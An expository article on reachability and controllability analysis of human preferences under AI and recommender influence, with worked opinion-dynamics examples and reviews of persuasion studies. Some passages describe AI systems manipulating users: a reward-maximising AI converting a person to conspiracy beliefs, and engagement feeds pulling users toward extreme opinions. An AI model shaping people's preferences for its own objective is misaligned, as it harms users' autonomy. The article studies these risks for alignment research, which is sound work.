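# Controllability and reachable sets of human preferences under AI influence

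## The question and the control terms it uses

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as aircraft and power grids. One part of it, reachability analysis, works out which conditions a system could reach with the available inputs. Some researchers now treat a person using an AI system the same way. The person's preferences are the condition that changes, and whatever the AI shows or tells the person is the input. The question is how far the AI could move those preferences, rather than how far it does move them.

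The two answers can differ greatly. A news feed with balanced coverage may leave its readers' views roughly unchanged, but could shift them a long way if it ranked the same stock of articles by a different rule. Measuring the readers gives information about the rule in use. A bound on what the feed could do would also cover untried rules, provided the description of how readers respond is right.

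The question arose from a difficulty in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. AI systems help form the preferences that much of this work treats as a fixed target. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argued that aligning AI to human preferences is futile unless one acknowledges that AI can change them. They pointed out that recommendations change what people do, and that people often come to like what they have been doing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that a test of whether expressed preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped them into wanting what it supplies. They recast alignment as a control problem over the path preferences take.

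### A news reader as a dynamical system

A small case with one reader, one issue and a news feed is enough to define the terms. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018) modelled this case in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes their model as one of the first to close the loop. The feed affects the reader's opinion, the opinion affects what the reader clicks on, and the clicks affect what the feed shows next. In control terms, the opinion is the state, the position an article takes on the issue is the input, and the click is the output, which is the part of the reader's behaviour that the feed can record.

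In the model, the reader's new opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the article's position. Readers absorb that position from the headline, whether or not they click. Their preference for agreeable news therefore doesn't enter the update rule, so any slant their opinion acquires comes from the feed's selection of articles.

A simplified version leaves out the pull of the first opinion, puts opinions on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support), and lets an article stand anywhere on that scale:

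x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t), with 0 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1 and x(0) = 0.3.

Here x(t) is the reader's opinion after t articles and u(t) is the position of the next article. Each article moves the reader's opinion a tenth of the way towards its own position, so one fully supportive article takes this reader from 0.3 to 0.37. The weights are round numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The output is whether the reader clicks. On this scale, the click rule of Rossi and colleagues gives a probability of x for a fully supportive article and 1 − x for a fully opposed one, or 30% and 70% at the start.

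The general form is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x may be a long list of numbers and f is the human response model, the rule that gives the next preference state from the present one and the input. U is the set of permitted inputs. Every result below is about f and U, and applies to a real person only as far as f and U accurately describe that person's responses and the inputs permitted.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

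The forward reachable set collects every state that some permitted sequence of inputs could produce from a given start:

R_N(x₀) = { x : some u(0), …, u(N−1) in U takes x₀ to x in N steps }.

If a reader's opinion starts at 0.3, ten fully opposed articles multiply it by 0.9 ten times, which gives 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.105. Ten fully supportive articles shrink its distance from 1 by the same factor, which gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.756. A feed that repeats a single intermediate position u moves the opinion to about 0.105 + 0.651u, so the ten-step reachable set is the whole interval from 0.105 to 0.756. After fifty steps the set runs from about 0.002 to 0.996, and in the long run it fills nearly all of the scale, although the reader never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

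The opinions a reader can reach depend on the available articles as well as on the reader. If the feed carried only positions between 0.2 and 0.6, the ten-step interval would shrink to between 0.235 and 0.495, and the reader could never move past 0.6. In the original model of Rossi and colleagues, every article takes one of the two extreme positions. This does not change the ends of the interval, but ten articles can then produce at most 1,024 different opinions within it.

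Definitions of the reachable set differ on whether it covers one moment or a stretch of time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) defines it as the states a system can be in after exactly a given duration, whereas *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) includes every state the system can pass through during a time window. In the reader's case, each interval contains the earlier ones, so the two definitions agree.

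The backward reachable set starts from the other end. Given a target set T, it collects the starting points from which T is within reach:

B_N(T) = { x₀ : some u(0), …, u(N−1) in U takes x₀ into T in N steps }.

Suppose T is strong support, an opinion of 0.9 or more. Within ten articles, the feed can bring only readers who start at about 0.713 or higher to that opinion. The reader at 0.3 is outside this ten-step set, because the feed needs at least nineteen articles to bring that reader to 0.9.

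Backward sets are useful where possible futures split. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A single convex shape drawn around all its possible positions includes the obstacle, so the forward check wrongly reports a possible collision. The backward check correctly finds that no start in the given region leads to one. Opinions can split too. If readers start between 0.4 and 0.6 and a feed shows each of them the extreme they lean towards, after ten articles they are either between 0.139 and 0.174 or between 0.826 and 0.861. A single interval around both groups would wrongly include the middle, where none of these readers could still be.

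### Some input, every input, or the input this policy picks

Both definitions above rest on the word "some". Replacing it changes the claim, as the one-step versions show:

- { x : f(x, u) is in T for some u in U }
- { x : f(x, u) is in T for every u in U }
- { x : f(x, π(x)) is in T }, where π is the policy, the rule by which the AI picks its input.

Ten articles can move the reader at 0.3 to an opinion of 0.7 or more, since ten supportive articles lead to 0.756, but not every sequence of ten does this. Whether a particular policy does depends on how it chooses articles. A feed that always shows the article more likely to be clicked will show this reader opposition every time and lead to an opinion of 0.105. A feed that always shows the midpoint leads to 0.430. Both feeds have the same reachable set because they have the same articles and the same reader.

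Rossi and colleagues' main finding, that personalised recommendations favour more extreme opinions, is a claim about a policy. Their feed usually repeats whichever position has drawn the larger share of clicks and occasionally shows the other. More randomness weakens the effect on opinions but also reduces clicks.

Which version one needs depends on whether the target is a goal or something to avoid. Rober and colleagues could not compute exactly which states a neural network would steer into the target, so they put upper and lower bounds on the network's output. For a goal, they require that every input within those bounds lead there. For an obstacle, they look for any state from which some input within the bounds could lead there, because one such input is enough for a crash. A limit on AI influence resembles the obstacle case. To show that the reader cannot pass 0.756 in ten steps, one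 has to show that every permitted sequence stays below it. A single experiment in which people move a long way proves that some input moves them that far, but no number of experiments in which they hardly move can show what an untried input would do.

The order of the quantifiers also matters when something besides the AI acts on the person, because an AI that can watch and respond has more power over the person than one that must commit in advance. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) notes that published definitions of backward reachable sets differ in this order. For example, if friends and events add a disturbance w of up to 0.02 in either direction to the reader's opinion at each step, the feed might have to keep a reader who is at 0.5 within 0.01 of that value. If the feed receives w before selecting an article, it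 can do this for every w by choosing the article at 0.5 − 10w. No single article works for every w, because the possible results spread over 0.04 and the target is only 0.02 wide.

### Controllability

A system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second. The definition puts no limit on the size of the inputs. For a linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) with n numbers in its state, there is a standard test:

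rank [ B  AB  …  Aⁿ⁻¹B ] = n.

The columns are the directions in which inputs can push the state, either at once or through the system's own later motion. A system passes the test if these directions together span the whole space. Usage varies here too. Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, calls a system that passes this test "reachable" and keeps "controllable" for the ability to bring any state to zero. In discrete time, a system can be controllable in this sense without being reachable. One of his examples falls to zero in two steps without any input, but no input can take it from zero to certain other states.

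The news reader passes the test, but we learn little from this about the feed's actual power. Moving the reader from 0.3 to 0.9 in one step would take an article at position 6.3, on a scale that ends at 1. With articles that exist, the move takes nineteen steps. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends the single-reader model to many users and topics. Its system is controllable because each user has a separate input on each topic. The model penalizes the platform for strong inputs but sets no hard limit on them, and opinions can grow without bound when the platform's objective rewards engagement too heavily. That could not happen on a scale with ends and with a finite stock of articles.

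A feed can also strongly influence a reader whose views fail the test. Suppose a reader has views on two issues, each following the rule above, and every article takes the same position on both. The rank is then 1 instead of 2, and the gap between the two views shrinks by a tenth at each step whatever the feed shows. The feed can still drive both views close to 1.

### Invariant and controlled invariant sets

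Reachability concerns where the person could go. Invariance concerns whether the person stays within limits, and the same quantifiers come back. A set S is invariant under a policy if a person who starts in S never leaves while that policy runs. It is invariant under every input if no permitted sequence leads out. It is controlled invariant if, from each state in S, some permitted input keeps the next state in S:

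for every x in S there is a u in U such that f(x, u) is in S.

If the agreed range for the reader's opinion is 0.2 to 0.4, that interval is controlled invariant, because an article that matches the reader's present opinion leaves it unchanged. Every other interval on the scale is controlled invariant for the same reason, so the property guarantees little about an AI that has aims other than keeping the reader in the range. The click-seeking feed, for example, moves the reader from 0.3 to below 0.2 in four articles. The whole scale is the only closed interval that the reader's opinion is certain to stay inside under every permitted input.

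In richer models a controlled invariant set can be hard to find, and a person may be within the limits with no way of staying there. Biel, in *Geometric Theory for Constrained Linear Systems*, works through a system with two state variables, each of which must stay between −10 and 10. From the state (5, −10), the second variable jumps to 20 at the next step whatever the input. To find the states that can be kept within the limits forever, one discards those from which every input breaks the limits at the next step, then those from which every input leads to a discarded state, and so on until there are no more to discard. In Biel's example this takes 33 rounds. The remaining states form the maximum controlled invariant set, which *Convex computation of the maximum controlled invariant set for polynomial control systems* (2013) describes as all the starting states that admissible inputs can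 keep within the constraints forever.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) defines a situation as safe if some AI policy avoids failure for all the human behaviour the designers allow for. Where the AI's own aims are the worry, something also has to make the AI follow that policy. The paper proposes a safety filter for this, a runtime check that changes the AI's intended action only when that action would lead out of the set of safe situations.

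### Observability

All of this assumes that the present state is known. A system is observable if one can work out its starting state from a finite record of inputs and outputs. Żak gives a rank test for linear systems that mirrors the one for controllability. The test fails when two different starting states would produce the same record. This happens with the reader who has views on two issues if the feed records only reactions to the first issue and the second view does not affect them. Two readers who differ only on the second issue then produce the same record, however long it runs. Even on the first issue, one click is weak evidence, because a reader at 0.3 and a reader at 0.5 will both often click on an opposed article. Each article shown to learn the reader's opinion also changes that opinion.

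Uncertainty about the state widens the reachable set. If an auditor knows only that the reader starts somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the ten-step interval grows from 0.105–0.756 to 0.070–0.791. In this model the extra width shrinks over time, because the starting opinion counts for a tenth less after every article. By fifty steps, the starting opinion hardly affects the interval.

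## What the preference state contains

A reachable set covers only what its state describes. The news reader's state was a single opinion, so the calculation could not show whether a feed might also change the reader's mood, their trust in newspapers or their views on other issues. Leaving something out of the state can also make the calculation wrong for the opinion itself. If readers who trust the feed move twice as far per article as readers who don't, one reader of each kind, both starting at 0.3, will hold different opinions after the same article, and no rule based on opinion alone can be right for both.

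### World, preferences and beliefs

Kanwal and Tran keep three things in the state. Write s for the state of the world (they use x), θ for the preference state and b for what the person believes about the world. Their rule for the next step is then

(s(t+1), θ(t+1), b(t+1)) ~ P( · | s(t), θ(t), b(t), a(t), m(t)).

The sign ~ means that the next state is random, with probabilities P that depend on everything after the bar. The input has two parts. The AI's policy picks the action a, such as which article to recommend. Designers and institutions set the interaction structure m, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks people what they want. Asking can itself change what people want. The reachable set is larger if m can vary as well as a. If an auditor holds m fixed when studying a video app, the results apply only to its present layout, and the auditor has to repeat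 the work when the company adds autoplay.

The preference state θ has four layers in this account. Short-term wants are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Instrumental goals are preferences for actions as means to an outcome. Identity covers lasting plans, standards and commitments, including views about which urges to act on. Values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, are the most abstract. The layers can conflict, as when someone takes on more work to support their family and then has no time to spend with them.

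Reachable sets for different layers could differ greatly in size, and we can infer little about values that last a decade from a set computed for wants that last an evening. But Kanwal and Tran give no rates of change and leave open how to divide θ into layers, and their model cannot be used to compute a reachable set until P is specified.

### Rewards that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build on the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that scores each step. Their dynamic-reward version lets the scoring change as well:

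M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

Carroll and colleagues call θ the cognitive state and include in it anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions. In this model, θ therefore includes what Kanwal and Tran call b. S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of possible values of θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ after action a. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to the move from s to s′ under action a.

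In the simplest example, Bob has two cognitive states, his natural state and a state in which he believes conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories he becomes a believer, and if it does nothing he returns to his natural state. The AI can produce either state in one step, so Bob is fully controllable. He scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a believer. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

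Carroll and colleagues count a value of θ as reachable if it has a positive probability of occurring at some time under some policy. To keep the analysis simple, they assume that all of Θ is reachable. This excludes cognitive states that people may aspire to but no policy could produce, such as that of the fully informed and impartial observer whom some philosophers use as a standard. Including such states would require further contested judgments about whose evaluations count. It would also tighten one of the paper's criteria, which accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function in Θ, because a state that nobody could ever be in might then rule out a policy.

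An auditor faces the reverse problem of finding the reachable part of Θ. The definition is also too broad for an audit. A state counts as reachable if there is any positive probability of reaching it, so if random events in the model can shift θ by any amount, every state is reachable. The set also includes states the person would have reached without the AI, because doing nothing is one of the policies.

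### Preference, belief, mood and choice

Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly, as any conscious or automatic mental process that makes a person like or dislike something. Preferences concern how the world ought to be, while beliefs concern how it is. A choice is behavior that depends on both.

Suppose a town plans a bypass, and one resident cares only about whether it will cut traffic. The resident thinks this is 30% likely, so their support is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI shows them a traffic study, they revise the probability to 80%, and their support rises to 0.8. If the preference state contains only support, the AI has moved it by half the scale. But if the state contains the belief separately from the wish for less traffic, the AI has changed the belief and not the preference.

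The second description is more informative, but a limit on θ alone would permit the same change even if the study were forged. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* recounts an extreme version of separating θ from the rest of the state, in which the economists Stigler and Becker argue that prices, incomes and other circumstances can explain all differences in what people consume, without any change in preferences. In such a model, the reachable set of preferences has one member whatever the AI does, because every change occurs in another part of the state.

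Carroll and colleagues leave open what counts as a change of reward. They doubt that changed beliefs or a full stomach should generally count, but current methods of learning rewards from human feedback do not separate these from preferences. Someone who has just had breakfast will rate a second one poorly, and these methods would record that as a new reward function. For an influence bound, it seems safer to keep beliefs and moods in the state and limit changes to them too.

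Experiments show that persuasion can affect people's attitudes and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. In the first experiment, models told to supply facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other persuasive instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount in both cases (12 and 13 percentage points). Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the effects on support and on signing showed no correlation (r = 0.05), although 15 combinations are too few to rule out a moderate one.

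Support rose mainly among people who had not backed the petition before, while signing rose mainly among people who had. A model with support as its only state variable would miss most of those extra signatures because it cannot represent someone who agrees as much as before but is now ready to act. Attitude and choice can also move together. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI changed attitudes more than professional fundraisers did, and this advantage extended to real donations.

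In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of it every weekday for four weeks. Compared with versions that avoided a relationship, the relationship-seeking ones improved mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no discernible effect on emotional health, and they raised belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points. Users found them less engaging as the weeks went by, yet reported more sadness at parting by the end. A single number for "preference for this chatbot" would therefore hide the fact that users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

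### Coordinates and distance

The scale for each number in the preference state is also a choice. Replacing each number with a one-to-one function of it doesn't change which preference states are reachable, but it can change how large the reachable set looks. The news reader's opinion could range over an interval 0.651 wide after ten articles and 0.995 wide after fifty, about one and a half times as wide. In log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), the widths are 3.3 and 12.1, so the second is nearly four times the first, because log-odds stretch the two ends of the scale.

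The measure of distance matters even more. Suppose θ is a list of scores for three options, at first (2, 1, 0), and the person picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. This rule is the usual one in reward learning, though Carroll and colleagues call it clearly wrong as a model of people. Kanwal and Tran match the distance to the form of the preferences:

- For a list of parameters, they suggest Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind.
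- For choice probabilities, they suggest measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which in base 2 runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
- For rankings, they mention Kendall's measure, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order.

A fourth measure comes from work on reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which first removes a kind of adjustment to the rewards that cannot affect which policy is best, then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting functions. EPIC is a pseudometric, so two different functions can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property ideal for recognizing reward functions that are equivalent but have different numbers. For three one-off options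 with equal weight, ρ is the correlation between the two lists of scores.

Here are three changes from (2, 1, 0) under each measure:

| New scores | Euclidean distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Pairs reversed | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6, 5) | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.85 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.31 |

Adding 5 to every score moves the scores the furthest in Euclidean distance but doesn't affect the person's choices. Doubling the scores raises the chance that the person picks the first option from 67% to 87%. Only the change with the smallest Euclidean distance gives the person a new favorite. If an AI could bring about just these three changes, the reachable set, including the starting point, would have four, three or two members, depending on whether the preference state contains scores, choice probabilities or a ranking.

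EPIC ignores the doubling because an ideal chooser would take the first option every time, with or without it. Real people are less consistent, so a limit defined by EPIC would miss a 20-point rise in the probability of one choice. Choice probabilities look like the best basis for a limit on influence, since they describe something an auditor can observe. But they depend on which options are on the menu, so Kanwal and Tran specify a fixed decision context for such comparisons. A shift that doesn't show on that menu may still show on another.

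### Change without the AI

A person's preferences would change even without the AI. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that preferences vary with hunger and arousal, shift with age, and respond to the person's own decisions. How much variation researchers find also depends on how they measure preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of people's appetite for risk and found self-reports more stable over time than behavior in choice tasks.

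Some of this movement is temporary. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) tests whether people who change their answers to a survey question have durably changed their minds or are fluctuating around a settled view. For most of the more than 500 questions in a US survey that interviewed the same people three times, fluctuation around a settled view fitted the answers better. A shift measured just after a conversation with an AI may likewise fade, and comparing the person's views before and after cannot distinguish that shift from ordinary fluctuation.

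The AI's effect should instead be measured from a baseline, which is the course the person's preferences would have taken without the AI or with a reference system in its place. Suppose that without the feed the news reader would read a newspaper whose articles all stand at 0.6. After ten articles their opinion would be 0.495. A feed that shows only articles at 0.3 keeps their opinion at 0.3, which is no change from the starting point but 0.195 below the baseline. The worst case also depends on the choice of reference point, although the reachable set does not. The furthest the feed can move this reader in ten articles is 0.456 upwards from the starting point, but 0.391 downwards from the baseline.

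Experimenters use a control group to estimate the baseline, which is the change that would have happened without the AI. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), beliefs moved towards the facts by 0.35 on average among people who heard from an AI bot and by 0.1 among people who did not. Without the control group, the bot would have appeared to cause the full 0.35 change.

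What the control group does also affects how much change a study can attribute to the AI. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), people became more attached to a financial misconception after putting it into words without AI. A chatbot instructed to discuss the misconception entrenched it further, and only that further increase is the chatbot's effect. For the same reason, the control group in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) recorded a spoken statement of their views. In the four-week chatbot trial, sadness at parting rose in every condition, so comparing the chatbot versions cannot show what would have happened over a month without any of them. Kirk and colleagues followed a second group who talked to the AI only once, but did not assign people to the two groups at random.

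Choosing a baseline is partly a judgment about what the AI ought to be compared with. Carroll and colleagues use inaction, which is hard to define for some systems and can favor doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran allow any reference policy and suggest a human tutor for educational software. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which citizens answer questions before and after organized discussion. Across 65 policy questions, the shifts produced by conversations with AI models correlated with those in earlier polls. But unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not narrow the gap between the political parties.

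The two formal models also use different comparisons with the baseline. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the average preference state under the AI's policy and the average under the reference policy. If a feed moves half its readers from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other half to 0.8, and all of them would have stayed at 0.5 without it, that distance is zero. Carroll and colleagues compare the whole probability distribution over θ's paths, and by their definition this feed has influenced its readers.

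## Reachable sets when people stay anchored to their first opinions

Given enough time, a feed could move the news reader almost anywhere on the scale, because nothing pulled the reader back. The full model of Rossi and colleagues includes a pull towards the reader's first opinion. Suppose the reader gives weight 0.6 to their current opinion, 0.1 to each article and 0.3 to the opinion they started with:

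x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + 0.1u(t) + 0.3x(0), with 0 ≤ u(t) ≤ 1 and x(0) = 0.3.

If the feed keeps repeating one position u, the opinion settles where x = 0.6x + 0.1u + 0.09, which gives x = 0.225 + 0.25u. The long-run interval runs from 0.225 to 0.475. Articles have the same weight as before, but the feed can no longer move this reader's opinion even to the middle of the scale.

With weight b on the article and weight c on the first opinion, the long-run interval is b/(b + c) wide, so its width depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A reader with b = 0.01 and c = 0.03 has an interval 0.25 wide, the same as a reader with larger weights in the same ratio, but takes longer to cross it. If c is zero, the interval is the whole scale, however small b is.

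A short experiment may therefore fail to show whether a limit exists. Suppose two readers start at 0.3 and give each article a weight of 0.01, but only the second is anchored, with a weight of 0.01 on their first opinion. After ten supportive articles they are at 0.367 and 0.364, a difference too small for a survey to detect. If the supportive articles continue, the first reader approaches 1 and the second approaches 0.65.

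### Evidence from group discussions

The anchor comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for groups. Each member repeatedly averages their opinion with the others' and always gives some weight to their first opinion. In earlier averaging models, almost any connected group ends up agreeing, whereas anchored members can keep disagreeing.

*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) tested the model on 30 groups of four students. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas about how confident one should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. The students wrote down their opinions privately, talked, and gave their final opinions. Each then divided 100 units of influence between themselves and the others, and the model used the share they kept as the weight on their first opinion. With these weights and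 no fitting, the model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with final opinions and at 0.81 with changes of opinion.

The students reported the weights after the discussion, so the test shows that the model describes finished discussions well. Computing a bound requires knowing the weights in advance, and the weights changed from issue to issue. Students who had swayed their group on earlier issues gave more weight to their own opinions on later ones.

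The experiment also gives a rough idea of how strong anchors can be. In this version of the model, a person who keeps a share w for themselves gives weight w to their first opinion, w(1 − w) to their current one and (1 − w)² to everyone else. If everyone else always argued for the same position, the width of the person's long-run range would be (1 − w)²/(w + (1 − w)²). The students kept about 64 units on average, which gives a range of about 17% of the scale. Applying this figure to an AI assumes that people would give it as much weight as the students gave three fellow students combined.

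Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked 80 people in 23 groups to divide the food for a sailing trip between carbohydrates, protein and fat. If people only average their preferences, no one can end up outside the range of their group's first preferences. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with final positions, which is a good result for a forecast. But eight of the 80 people ended up outside that range, so it was not a strict limit, unless the researchers mismeasured their preferences.

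In another of the paper's experiments, 104 people worked on a budgeting problem that had one correct answer. About a third were wrong at first, yet all 27 groups that reached agreement chose the correct answer. Averaging can produce this only if the members who were wrong give nearly all their weight to those who were right. So the weights seem to depend on what people say as well as on who says it. An AI with better arguments, or arguments that merely seem better, might therefore get more weight than a fellow student would.

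Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, cite the view that this is the only model of opinion change supported by a sustained series of experiments on people. That partly reflects how seldom researchers have used experimental data to test such models, which *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* points out. The support for this model comes from small and medium-sized groups, as *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes, and not from social networks with a recommender.

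### Bounds for a network

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, treat the recommender as an extra member of the network, whose opinion is the position of the item it shows. Everyone gets the same item at the same time, as viewers of a television channel do. The users' opinions then follow

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Λx(0).

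Row i of the matrix A holds the weights user i gives to the users' current opinions, and the i-th entry of B is the weight user i gives to the feed. Λ is a diagonal matrix of anchor weights. Each user's weights add up to 1. (The *Tutorial* uses Λ for the opposite quantity, a person's openness to influence.)

To find where opinions settle under a constant input, set x(t+1) and x(t) to the same value x*:

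(I − A)x* = Bu + Λx(0), so x* = (I − A)⁻¹(Bu + Λx(0)).

The inverse exists if every user either has an anchor or is influenced, directly or through others, by someone who has one. It equals I + A + A² + …, where the successive terms stand for influence that arrives directly, through one other person, through two, and so on. None of these matrices has a negative entry, so a higher u cannot lower anyone's settled opinion. The lowest opinions come from u = 0 and the highest from u = 1:

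l = (I − A)⁻¹Λx(0) and m = (I − A)⁻¹(B + Λx(0)).

Suppose there are two people. The first gives weight 0.25 to the second, 0.25 to the feed and 0.5 to their own first opinion, which is 0.3. The second gives weight 0.4 to the first, 0.4 to the feed and 0.2 to their own first opinion, which is 0.5. In matrix form,

A = [[0, 0.25], [0.4, 0]], B = (0.25, 0.4), Λ = diag(0.5, 0.2), x(0) = (0.3, 0.5).

Here (I − A)⁻¹ is [[1, 0.25], [0.4, 1]] divided by 0.9, and Λx(0) is (0.15, 0.1). The bounds are l ≈ (0.194, 0.178) and m ≈ (0.583, 0.733). The lower bound is where opinions settle if the feed always shows opposition. If the feed disappeared instead, and both people redistributed its weight among their other sources in proportion to the existing weights, their opinions would settle at about 0.329 and 0.386.

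The widths of the two ranges are m − l = (I − A)⁻¹B ≈ (0.389, 0.556), which do not depend on the first opinions. If both people started at 0.9, their ranges would move up to 0.550–0.939 and 0.400–0.956 but keep the same widths. An auditor would therefore need to know the weights, but not anyone's opinions, to calculate how wide a range of opinions a feed can produce in each person.

The feed can also influence people indirectly, through others. If the first person stopped reading the feed and transferred its weight to the second person's opinion, the feed could still move the first person's opinion across a quarter of the scale.

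An auditor can find an upper limit on everyone's width without knowing who listens to whom. Each person's width is a weighted average of the other people's widths, a 1 for the feed and a 0 for the anchor. The person with the widest range listens to nobody with a wider one, so their width is at most their own b/(b + c). Nobody's width can therefore exceed the largest value of b/(b + c) in the network. In the example, the two values are 0.333 and 0.667, and both widths are below 0.667. The first person's width of 0.389 is above their own value of 0.333, so a person's own value does not always limit their width.

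### Which opinions in the box are reachable

Sprenger and colleagues describe the reachable steady states as those between l and m in every component. These states form a box (a rectangle for two people), but a single constant input reaches only the straight segment from l to m. The feed cannot hold the first person at 0.194 and the second at 0.733, because any input that raises one person's opinion also raises the other's. An input that changes over time can leave the segment. If the two people have settled at l and the feed then shows one fully supportive item, they move to (0.444, 0.578), slightly off the segment. The box is therefore an outer bound that contains every state the feed can achieve in the long run and some that it cannot.

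The bound holds for every sequence of inputs. Because A and B have no negative entries, replacing any item with a more supportive one never lowers later opinions. Every trajectory therefore lies between those produced by constant opposition and constant support from the feed, which converge to l and m. People who start inside the box never leave it, so it is invariant under every input. For the reader without an anchor, the only such set was the whole scale.

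If inputs could be any size, the same feed could move these two people to any pair of opinions, because the system passes the rank test. The anchors and the ends of the scale together limit which pairs it can reach.

Most feeds show different items to different people. If this one did, the two people would settle as follows:

| Feed to person 1 | Feed to person 2 | Opinion of person 1 | Opinion of person 2 | Gap (2 minus 1) |
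|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.178 | −0.017 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.472 | 0.289 | −0.183 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.306 | 0.622 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.583 | 0.733 | 0.150 |

Personalization does not let the feed move either person further, since the extremes are still l and m, but it more than doubles the largest gap the feed can create between them. A limit on each person's opinion would not restrict this gap, so someone who worries about polarization would need to limit the gap as well.

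### When the anchor moves

All these bounds treat the first opinion and its weight as fixed. The *Tutorial* mentions that a person's anchor may differ from their first opinion and may come from the media. If the AI helps set the anchor, x(0) is partly an input, and changing it moves the box.

The anchor may also drift. Suppose the single reader in the opening example sees only supportive articles, settles at 0.475, and after a while regards that as their own view. The feed can then move them to 0.606, then to 0.705 after another such change, and eventually arbitrarily close to 1. The limit of 0.475 therefore holds only while the reader stays anchored to 0.3.

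Ristache and colleagues study an attacker who changes the weights but not people's first opinions. The attacker recruits a few people as "stooges", who ignore everyone else and keep repeating their own opinion. In many of the real networks they tested, turning a small fraction of people into stooges shifted the median opinion enough to matter in a close election. They also proved that finding the best set of stooges is NP-hard, as is approximating the best result within any constant factor. Both results apply to an auditor looking for the worst case, who has to solve the same problem.

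### What an engagement-seeking feed does

Sprenger and colleagues also simulated two recommenders designed for engagement. The simulated users are more likely to engage with an item the closer it is to their own opinion, although agreement does not affect how far the item moves them. The simpler recommender always shows the average of the users' current opinions. The other is given all the weights and plans 50 steps ahead.

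In the two-person example, the simpler recommender would bring the opinions to about 0.332 and 0.374. Both are within 0.012 of where they would settle without a feed, although the same feed could raise the second person's opinion by 0.348.

The simulations covered 1,000 random networks of 20 users. In the sparsest networks, the average user's opinion shifted by only 0.5% from where it would have settled without a recommender, but the largest shift was 92.5% with planning and 91.6% without. These percentages are relative to the user's opinion without a recommender, so even a small move along the scale, such as from 0.10 to 0.19, can count as 90%. Shifts were much smaller in densely connected networks. Planning brought little extra engagement.

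Planning had a larger effect in a case that the researchers built by hand. One of six users held the most extreme opinion, 0, and never changed it. The other five started between 0.59 and 0.83, had weak anchors and paid no attention to the extremist, who could influence them only through the feed. Because the recommender had to show everyone the same item, it did best in the long run by drawing the five towards the one person who would not move. Its objective included no term for extremism. The planning version cut the long-run mismatch between items and opinions by 57% compared with the simpler one, and shifted opinions 24.9% further on average.

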